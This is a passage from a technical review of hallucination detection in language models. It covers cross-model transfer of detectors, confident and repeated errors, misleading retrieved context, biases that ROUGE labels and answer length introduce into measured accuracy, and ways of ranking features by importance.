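A detector trained on one model's probabilities usually performs much worse on another's. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama version of HALT to log-probabilities from Qwen, macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. The Qwen version fell from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's log-probabilities, about the same as random guessing (0.507).

One cause is that models differ in how confident they are when they are right or wrong. Suppose one model typically gives a correct year a probability of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.60, while a second, more confident model gives 0.99 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.75 separates right from wrong answers for the first model but accepts the second model's wrong answers as correct. The second model still gives correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, so a higher threshold would separate them. Since macro-F1 depends on the threshold,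 some of HALT's loss may come from using a threshold that doesn't suit the new model.

A new threshold is not enough if the features relate to errors differently in the new model. On reading comprehension, TopK had an AUROC of 0.451 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.745 for GPT-5.4, so wrong answers tended to have slightly lower uncertainty than correct ones for GPT-4.1-mini but higher uncertainty for GPT-5.4. The number of candidates does not explain this, because TopK's AUROC was still only 0.463 when GPT-4.1-mini was limited to one candidate. A classifier trained on GPT-4.1-mini's outputs would learn the wrong weight for TopK on GPT-5.4.

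Language models also divide text into tokens differently. A year may be one token for one model and four for another, which changes where the uncertainty appears and how many tokens it covers. A sequence model trained on spikes at a single token may then perform poorly when the same uncertainty is spread over several.

LOS-Net had similar difficulty. Without retraining, it did better than guessing on new models but did not beat simple probability scores. Bar-Shalom and colleagues then trained it on labelled answers from the new model for 10 passes through the data instead of 300 or more, which took under a minute. After this training, it beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 cases. In 16 of 18, it also beat a network given the same short training from scratch, so some of what LOS-Net learned from the first model was useful for the second. Results were similar when the model stayed the same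 and the dataset changed.

Villani and colleagues designed their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) to be comparable across models. Its reference distribution adjusts for differences in confidence between models, but it cannot correct a feature whose relationship to hallucination is reversed. The adjustment also still requires a sample of answers from each new model.

Training a detector for each model takes little computing time, since HALT trains in 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor. Getting labels is a bigger obstacle. With teacher forcing, a developer can reuse the same 60,000 labelled responses for any open model by running them through it. This doesn't work through OpenAI's main interface, which returns log-probabilities only for the model's own output. For a model available only this way, the developer has to collect and label new answers.

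## Confident and repeated errors

Token probabilities and repeated sampling can reveal an error only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly gives 1925 a probability of 0.97 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. The year's log-probability is −0.03, and there is about a 74% chance that ten independent samples are all 1925, in which case their semantic entropy is zero. Correct answers often have the same values, so a detector that uses only these signals can't distinguish them from this error.

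### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked instead for confident errors on questions the model had already answered correctly. They first asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and counted the model as knowing the answer if it was right every time.

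They then asked the same question after a different opening. One opening had a childlike tone and requested help with a school project. The other contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test. If the model's greedy answer was now wrong, they counted it as a hallucination despite knowledge.

One study tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the margin between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the study used equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers to choose the threshold that minimized the total number of hallucinations classed as certain and correct answers classed as uncertain. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were classed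 as certain.

"Certain" is relative here. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA with the childlike opening, the threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the hallucinations exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, about 20% of the hallucinations had a probability of 0.9 or more, a much more serious problem for a detector.

Any imperfect signal misses some errors even at the best threshold, so Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the same questions caused confident errors under both openings. When they measured confidence by first-token probability for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that caused a confident error under either opening did so under both. The overlap between random sets of hallucinations of the same size was below 4%. Some questions therefore cause confident errors repeatedly. But across all models and measures the overlap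 was only 7–36%, so in most cases the other opening produced a correct answer or a less certain wrong one. A detector that varies the prompt as well as the random seed might catch some of these errors.

### Knowledge and certainty in HACK

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and whether it gives the wrong answer with high certainty.

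| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model does not know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A model was again counted as knowing an answer if it was correct six times out of six. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters met this standard on about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one-third of the Natural Questions. On nearly all the others, they were wrong all six times. Simhi and colleagues put new openings before the questions, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. The models then got 4–14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

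To check that the test measured knowledge, the researchers used steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering can't supply a missing fact, so it should work better when the model already encodes the answer. It corrected 13–21% of errors on questions classed as known and 5–7% on those classed as unknown. This supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although steering left most errors on both uncorrected.

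Between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations despite knowledge had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The table shows the percentages for three of the six models in the main comparison.

| Certainty measure | Questions | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
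| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Margin | TriviaQA | 18.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 |
| Margin | Natural Questions | 42.1 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 |

For the original Mistral model, semantic entropy leaves far fewer high-certainty errors than the token measures do. This advantage disappears after instruction tuning, the training to follow requests that almost all deployed models have had.

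These percentages cover only errors on questions the model could answer correctly. Mistral 7B could answer 7,108 of the Natural Questions, but it got about 9% of them (roughly 650) wrong under realistic openings. About 260 of those errors, or less than 4% of the 7,108 questions, were highly certain by first-token probability. The model never answered another 14,689 questions correctly. *HACK* does not report how many errors on such questions are certain, but a detector has to handle them too.

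### How often every sample agrees

Counts are higher when they include all hallucinations, whether or not the model knows the correct answer. In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues reported how often all the sampled answers to a hallucinated query were grouped as having the same meaning, which makes semantic entropy zero. Across their seven tasks, the share ranged from 39% for ambiguous questions to 99% for financial summaries.

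Some of these groups probably contain real disagreements, because grouping by embedding similarity can merge two long summaries that differ in one figure. Von Neumann entropy, which skips the grouping, did much better than semantic entropy on GPT-5.4's summaries. It didn't help on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, where its AUROC was only 0.468.

Token probabilities can still help when all the answers to a query agree. Among such queries, the median token uncertainty, as measured by the TopK score, was higher for hallucinated queries than for correct ones on every task except reading comprehension, six of the seven in total. But 21–56% of these hallucinated queries, depending on the task, had lower token uncertainty than the median correct one, so both agreement and token uncertainty wrongly suggested that their answers were correct.

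Token probabilities could catch the remaining 44–79%, but a detector that flags every query with higher token uncertainty than the median correct query also flags half of the correct queries in this group. If token uncertainty carried no information, 50% of the hallucinated queries would still lie above that median, so 79% is moderately better than chance and 44% is slightly worse.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that even when instruction-tuned models are uncertain, their answers may vary little in meaning, and proposes training them to give more varied answers. Raising the temperature can also increase variety. Pawar and colleagues found that, on multi-step questions, the share of queries whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. Neither method helps when the model gives almost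 all its probability to the wrong answer.

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all gave an answer with the same meaning. They counted these errors in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

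The sampling temperature in that study was 0.5, which makes repetition more likely. If a model at temperature 1 gives a wrong answer a probability of 80% and a single alternative 20%, the chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer is about 4% at temperature 1 and 40% at 0.5. Some of the self-consistent errors would therefore have shown disagreement at a higher temperature.

### Misleading context

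A false passage in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong, which is a risk for systems that search for documents and add them to the question. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions so that they contained plausible falsehoods. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the false one.

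With the false passage, the models answered many questions wrong in nearly every sample. The researchers then examined the questions that a model answered correctly in more than 60% of samples without a passage but in less than 40% with a false one. On these questions, uncertainty fell or stayed low and varied less between answers, although a model that detected the conflict between the passage and its training should have become less certain.

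In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B answers "Joe Biden" when asked who the US president is, which was correct when the model was trained. When first told, falsely, that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it answers "Oliver Trump". The scores that Zhou and colleagues list for the leading candidate tokens correspond to a probability of about 98% for the first token of "Joe Biden" and over 99.99% for the first token of "Oliver Trump". By every token-level feature at that position, the false answer would appear less likely to be a hallucination.

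The evidence for the full set of questions is less direct. The uncertainty measure uses the model's raw scores, before they become probabilities, and falls whenever the highest scores rise. Adding the same amount to every raw score lowers this uncertainty but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a detector based on log-probabilities might show a smaller change. The comparison also covers only the most confident tokens in each answer, so a detector based on the least confident token could still pick up a warning sign.

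An answer that repeats a false claim from a source passage is factually wrong but faithful to the source. The model's high confidence may even be appropriate if the task is to report what the passage says. To find the error, a detector would have to check whether the passage is true, and output signals contain little information about that.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Tan and colleagues measured how much harder repeated errors are to detect. They tested each detector on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, once with only self-consistent errors among the wrong answers and once with only inconsistent ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

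| Signal | Repeated errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on the same model and a second one | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Of the three output signals, semantic entropy is the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. A repeated error has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so at best it ties with a correct answer. If 90% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, because each tie counts as half. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, loses much less accuracy on repeated errors and is usually the best of the three at detecting them.

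The effect on a detector's overall accuracy depends on the share s of hallucinated answers that are repeated errors. Because AUROC is an average over pairs of answers,

AUROC = s × (AUROC for repeated errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC for other errors)

For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on other errors. If 30% of the hallucinations were repeated errors, the overall AUROC would be about 0.75.

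The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the AUROC of semantic entropy for the tasks that Pawar and colleagues used. Hallucinated queries with a single group can at best tie with the correct ones, so the AUROC can't exceed 1 minus half their share of all hallucinated queries. The limit is 0.805 when 39% of hallucinated queries have a single group, and 0.505, barely above guessing, when 99% do.

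Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some confident errors. If it gave 100 answers a probability of 97% each, about three would be wrong, and finding them would require information other than the probability, which is the same for all 100.

### What other signals recover

The main reply to this argument is that a model's activations can contain information about an error that its output does not show. The table supports this, since probes on the model's own activations rank a repeated error above a correct answer 75–86% of the time, far more often than log-probability or semantic entropy does. Those probes were trained on questions from the same dataset. When Tan and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other, the range fell to 69–79%.

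A second model helps further because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the first probe's. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.81–0.93 on self-consistent errors.

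In one test, on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on the second model alone, Llama 3.1 70B, had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own activations. This suggests that a second model could be used to check commercial models that return only text, although the probe would still need labelled answers for training.

Other models can also help, without access to any activations. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with those of a few others of similar size. Its score is the average similarity among the model's own answers minus their average similarity to the other models' answers. If these are 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.55. On five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers, disagreement between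 models was higher for wrong answers precisely when each model agreed with itself. Adding this score to the usual consistency score improved the ranking of answers. The method can't catch an error that all the models share, such as a popular misconception.

Probes also miss many confident errors. In the *HACK* experiments, Simhi and colleagues found that probes caught more of the highly certain errors than methods based on sampling or prompting. Adding extra examples of these errors to a probe's training data improved the result by a further 1–5%, but the probes still missed many. Zhou and colleagues report that probes usually beat average log-probability, but they tested this without misleading passages, so the result doesn't show that probes can detect errors caused by false context.

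The evidence for probes is least favourable on errors that follow a strong statistical pattern, such as assigning a Russian birthplace to anyone whose surname ends in "kov". Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on invented biographies and controlled how often a surname determined details such as the birth city. As the link grew stronger, detection accuracy dropped sharply for perplexity, entropy and probes.

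They then tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated association roughly, by counting how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector, including the probe, became less accurate as the association grew stronger. In the group with the strongest associations, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

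## How labels and answer length distort measured accuracy

An AUROC compares a detector's scores with labels, and the labels are sometimes wrong. Random labelling errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Errors that depend on some property of the answer are worse, because they inflate the AUROC of any feature that follows the same property. Answer length is the best-documented such property. Widely used labelling programs count many long answers as wrong even when they are true, and many output-level features rise or fall with length.

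### How word overlap penalises long answers

The most common of these programs is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Researchers usually combine the two into an F1 score and label an answer hallucinated if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

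Suppose the reference answer to the Eiffel Tower question is just "1889". A correct answer of n words shares one word with it, so precision is 1/n, recall is 1, and

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

| Answer | Words | F1 | Label at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1 | 1.00 | Correct |
| It opened in 1889 | 4 | 0.40 | Correct |
| The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1889 | 9 | 0.20 | Hallucinated |

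At this threshold, the program counts every correct answer of six or more words as a hallucination. It also accepts some false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate detectors, gives the example of a model that answers "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the program marks the answer correct.

A label like this can make a useless feature look good. Suppose 50 of 100 answers to such questions are correct and 50 are false, and half of each group is long. Length is unrelated to truth, so its real AUROC is 0.5. But the program marks the 25 long correct answers as hallucinated. The 25 answers still labelled correct are all short, while 50 of the 75 labelled hallucinated are long. If each answer labelled hallucinated is paired with each one labelled correct, the first is longer in two-thirds of the pairs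 and the same length in the rest, which gives length an AUROC of 0.83. A detector with a real AUROC of 0.80 that doesn't depend on length would score only 0.70 on the same labels, because a third of the answers labelled hallucinated are correct.

Many features depend on answer length. The log-probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, and averaging over tokens often doesn't remove the dependence on length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that perplexity and mean token entropy tended to fall as Llama 3.1 8B's answers got longer on translation, arithmetic and news summaries. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where ten predictable words lowered the perplexity of an answer containing a doubtful year.

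### Rescoring detectors with a judging model

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much the choice of label affects measured accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were told to answer questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), TriviaQA and SQuAD as briefly as possible. The researchers labelled each answer once with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives AUROC on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers. EigenScore, included for comparison, measures the consistency of a model's internal activations over several answers.

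| Signal | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Length of the answer | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.825 | 0.654 | 0.890 | 0.643 |

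With ROUGE labels, answer length has a higher AUROC than every detector in the study for both models. When the judge's labels are used instead, its AUROC falls by 0.22 for Llama and 0.30 for Mistral, and semantic entropy scores highest. But ROUGE labels do not inflate every detector's score. For Llama on TriviaQA, switching to the judge's labels raised the AUROC of perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789 and that of semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832.

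The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower number. Measured from the starting value, the drop is about 31%. A more informative measure is the detector's lead over the 0.5 expected from guessing, which shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

The two labels disagree so much because Mistral often gave long answers when asked for short ones. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct. When the prompt included five example questions with answers of one or two words, the figures were 20.9% for ROUGE and 35.8% for the judge. With these examples, the gap for Llama almost closed, at 28.1% and 29.2%. Examples make answers more like the references, so they reduce labelling error without necessarily making the model more accurate.

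#### The human check

To compare the two labeling methods, the researchers had three people judge each of 200 Mistral answers. Against those judgments, the judging model had an F1 of 0.832 and ROUGE had 0.565. They deliberately chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures aren't estimates of how often ROUGE is wrong in general.

The description of the sample is also hard to reconcile with the results. If two yes-or-no labels conflict on every answer, exactly one of them is correct for each true case, so their recalls add up to 1. Both recalls are 0.957, so the methods must have agreed on many of the answers. The text also describes ROUGE's precision as high in one place and extremely low in another, while the results table gives 0.401. The check supports the judging model but is weak evidence for the size of the difference.

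#### Length inside the detectors

The study then correlated each detector's scores with answer length. EigenScore had a correlation of 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral, while semantic entropy had 0.436 and 0.631. EigenScore's correlations are high enough that answer length alone could predict much of its score.

Perplexity's correlation with answer length was 0.841 for Llama but −0.423 for Mistral. The negative correlation is hard to reconcile with Mistral's AUROC of 0.852. If Mistral's longer answers have lower perplexity and ROUGE marks longer answers as hallucinated, the AUROC should be below 0.5. No AUROC in the study is below 0.5, so the researchers may have reversed any score that would have produced one. If so, low perplexity predicted that ROUGE would mark an answer as hallucinated, and a developer who treated high perplexity as the warning sign would have got much worse results.

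Answer length is still somewhat useful for detecting hallucinations under the judge's labels. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral over the three question sets. For Mistral, this beat perplexity (0.635) and length-normalised entropy (0.659). Semantic entropy had a higher mean than length for both models (0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral), although the paper concludes that length rivals or exceeds detectors such as semantic entropy.

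Answer length may predict hallucinations partly because the study counts refusals as hallucinations. With examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about a quarter of the answers labelled as hallucinations. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a one-word answer, but it makes no false claim about the subject.

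#### The repetition experiment

In the last test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The other two question sets showed the same pattern.

ROUGE's formula may explain this result. Five copies of the one-word answer "1889" have an F1 of 0.33 and still pass, but five copies of "It opened in 1889" have an F1 of 0.10 and fail. If the labels are computed on the repeated text, they increasingly depend on whether the original answer was very short, which any length-dependent score can predict. The paper doesn't name the detector used for these figures, so the experiment shows a flaw in the evaluation but not which detectors benefit most from it.

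### When labelling errors are harmless

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when imperfect labels distort a comparison. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated. If labelling errors are unrelated to a detector's scores among answers that are truly correct, and also among those that are truly hallucinated, their result simplifies to

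measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.64. Both look worse than they are, but the better detector still scores higher as long as a + b is greater than 1, apart from chance variation in small samples.

The formula fails when the label errors are related to the detector's scores. The measured AUROC is too high if the correct answers mislabeled as incorrect are the ones the detector scores as suspicious, and too low if they are the ones it scores as reliable. The AUROC error then differs between detectors, so a larger test set doesn't correct their ranking. Answer length is only one possible cause of this relationship. Rare words, for example, could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

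Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight uncertainty scores, seven ways of labelling, four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Four annotators also judged each of 450 randomly chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The labels that agreed best with the annotators came from Qwen 2.5 72B, prompted to act as a judge, and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L recall, set to accept only answers containing every word of the reference in order, came next. Most of the other overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly with the annotators, and their best thresholds varied between question sets.

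The ranking of the detectors changed with the labeling method. Counts of tokens or characters were competitive when labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when labels came from the judging models. The probability of the whole answer also changed rank substantially.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that word overlap penalises correct long answers and that language models used as judges agree more closely with people than word overlap does. Santilli and colleagues provide the stronger evidence because their human sample is larger and random. They also explain why this scoring error changes the ranking of detectors instead of just adding noise.

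The studies disagree on how well answer length detects hallucinations once the labels are better. *The Illusion of Progress* presents it as a powerful signal, while Santilli and colleagues rank it last. Both findings can be true, because a signal can beat guessing and still rank last. But the length of a single answer did not rank last in *The Illusion of Progress*. It beat length-normalised entropy for Llama even without examples in the prompt (0.643 against 0.617, averaged over the question sets).

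The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves little room for length to vary. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers ranged from one word to more than 100 tokens. The studies also tested different detectors and mostly different models, so their rankings aren't directly comparable.

### Length in other benchmarks

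In medical imaging, output length alone can appear to detect hallucinations almost as well as a full set of features. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, asked six models three types of question about 856 chest X-rays, producing 15,408 outputs. A program compared the findings named in each output with those in the radiologist's report, and counted the output as hallucinated if it invented or omitted a finding. A logistic regression on length alone had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised it only to 0.858.

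Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk, but the type of question confounds this result. Requests for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the image, produced long outputs, and 97–99% of those from the five text-generating models counted as hallucinated. Yes-or-no questions produced short outputs, with hallucination rates of 21–65%. A detector can therefore score well just because the length of an output indicates which type of question the user asked.

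The published rates are enough to calculate how well a detector would do if it knew only the question type. The table compares this with the AUROC of answer length for the three models on which length did best.

| Model | Type of question only | Length |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.90 | 0.908 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.898 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.89 | 0.881 |

Length adds almost nothing to this comparison. Within a single type of question, its AUROC over all six models was 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, so it has some value for longer outputs but none for short ones. The gap between the regression's 0.843 and the 0.782 that Wang and Li report for raw length over all outputs is unexplained. A regression on one feature normally ranks answers in the same order as the feature itself, so the two figures probably come from different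 subsets.

There is good evidence that HALT, the sequence model trained on log-probabilities, is not just measuring length. Shapiro and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.56 on their ten kinds of task, compared with 0.72 for HALT. Hallucinated and correct answers also received different HALT scores at every length they examined. But 0.56 is an average over very different tasks. If longer answers are worse in some tasks and better in others, length could still strongly predict hallucination in some of them.

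### Is length always an artefact?

Length can predict hallucination even when people supply the labels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores with the number of tokens in the response. On the human-annotated RAGTruth responses, token count was the best signal for Llama 2 13B, with an AUROC of 0.75. The share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

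One reason is arithmetic. RAGTruth responses count as hallucinated if they contain at least one false span, and longer responses make more claims. If each claim has an independent chance e of being false, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 5% with one claim, 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. If an answer is labelled a hallucination whenever any of its claims is wrong, its length therefore helps predict its label, even though claims in long answers are as reliable as claims in short ones.

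Individual claims can also become less reliable as answers get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each biography into claims and searched for support in Wikipedia and search results. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Only the requested length changed, so the drop can't be due to longer answers covering more obscure people.

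*The Illusion of Progress* suggests that hallucinated answers grow longer partly because one error leads to others. Zhao and colleagues tested this by inserting an error into the first sentence and letting GPT-4o continue. The later sentences were no less accurate than those that followed the original opening (91.2% of claims supported, against 90.8%). A longer preceding text also made almost no difference. Accuracy did fall when the model had to write more on one topic. When it wrote 200 words each on a person's early life and career, 88.3% of claims were supported, compared with 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on each. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones.

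Whether answer quality rises or falls with length depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues found that translation quality hardly varied with length, since the source sentence largely determines how long a translation is. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell with length, probably because harder problems need more steps. The quality of one-sentence news summaries rose slightly with length, perhaps because longer summaries covered more of the article.

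When answer length is truly related to errors, it can help decide which answers a person should check first. However, length does not measure the model's uncertainty, and a length threshold stops working as soon as a developer changes the prompt to ask for shorter answers. Research on whether a feature detects uncertainty must therefore control for length, even where length is a valid predictor of errors.

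### Controls

The easiest control is to report the AUROC of answer length alone, using the same answers and labels as for the detector. If the detector was trained, the length baseline should be trained on the same data. The scores of a detector that barely beats this baseline may still contain information beyond length, so the next step is to compare answers of similar length.

Researchers can control for length by matching each hallucinated answer with a correct one of the same length, or by grouping answers by length and calculating AUROC within each group. Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth responses into fifths by length. Within these groups, the average AUROC of the token count fell to 0.54–0.57, as expected when lengths are nearly equal. For Mistral 7B, the probability of the whole answer kept an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups, so it contained information beyond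 length. For both Llama 2 models, its AUROC was near or below chance.

A third method separates a feature's direct relationship with length from the part that arises because wrong answers are longer. Gabriel and Wang did this for first-token confidence using partial correlation, which removes the effect of correctness from both variables before correlating them. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the correlation with length went from −0.16 to −0.02, so nearly all of it came from wrong answers being both longer and less confident. On TriviaQA, the correlation only went from −0.23 to −0.18, so a small direct relationship with length remained.

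*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) addresses the same question by measuring the correlation among correct answers only. It also compares false-positive rates for the shortest and longest quarters of the answers, at a threshold that catches 80% of hallucinations. Its own detector depends less on length than a score based on single words, but it still raised more false alarms on the longest responses. An overall AUROC would not show this difference, which reviewers of long documents would notice.

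Developers can also remove the length trend from the score. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts a score from length, then subtract the prediction. Suppose the line is 0.2 + 0.01 × length. A 50-token answer with a score of 0.9 has a predicted score of 0.7 and a corrected score of 0.2, while a 10-token answer with a score of 0.4 has a corrected score of 0.1. This step needs no labels. Where answer quality itself varies with length, they fit a second line to quality and add that trend back. This second step depends on an accurate quality measure, and using ROUGE-L F1 would put the length artefact back into the score.

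These controls do not correct wrong labels. ROUGE-L recall removes the penalty for long answers because it divides by the length of the reference, but a model can score well by listing several guesses. The answer "1887, 1889 or 1925" has a recall of 1 if the reference is any one of those years. Using a language model as the judge avoids both problems but can introduce others. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model supplies both the labels and part of the uncertainty score, its errors will make that score look more accurate than it is. They recommend checking the judge against human annotators on each new task.

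Repeating the evaluation with a second judge shows whether the conclusions depend on the choice of judge. When Agnimo and colleagues did this, the second judge marked fewer claims in long passages as hallucinated, but the comparison between uncertainty scores hardly changed. For long answers, labelling each claim separately removes the purely arithmetic advantage of length, because an answer with thirty claims then contributes thirty labels instead of one.

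## Ways of ranking features by importance

When a detector combines several features, researchers often want to know which matter most, but their reasons differ. A developer may want to know which features contribute little and can be dropped, especially if they require generating ten extra answers per question, while a scientist may want to know which signs of uncertainty accompany hallucination. The same feature can rank first on one question and last on the other. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that no single importance score can answer more than one of these questions.

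Suppose, for example, that a detector uses average token entropy (A), perplexity (B) and the number of different meanings among ten sampled answers (C). A and B give nearly the same information, while C gives different information. The developer trains a classifier on each combination of these features and measures its AUROC on new answers.

| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A, B or both | 0.70 |
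| C | 0.65 |
| C with A, B or both | 0.78 |

The next table ranks the features in three ways, all calculated from these AUROCs.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over guessing when used alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Loss when removed from the full set | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Shapley share | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.103 |

A and B rank first when each feature is used alone, but C ranks first on the other two measures.

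### One feature at a time

The simplest measure is a feature's own AUROC, or more exactly its distance from 0.5 in either direction. An alternative is the effect size, the difference between the two groups' averages in units of their typical spread:

d = (mean for hallucinated answers − mean for correct answers) / standard deviation within the groups

If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to d = 0.74, and an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to d = 0.54. A few extreme values can change d a lot but hardly affect AUROC.

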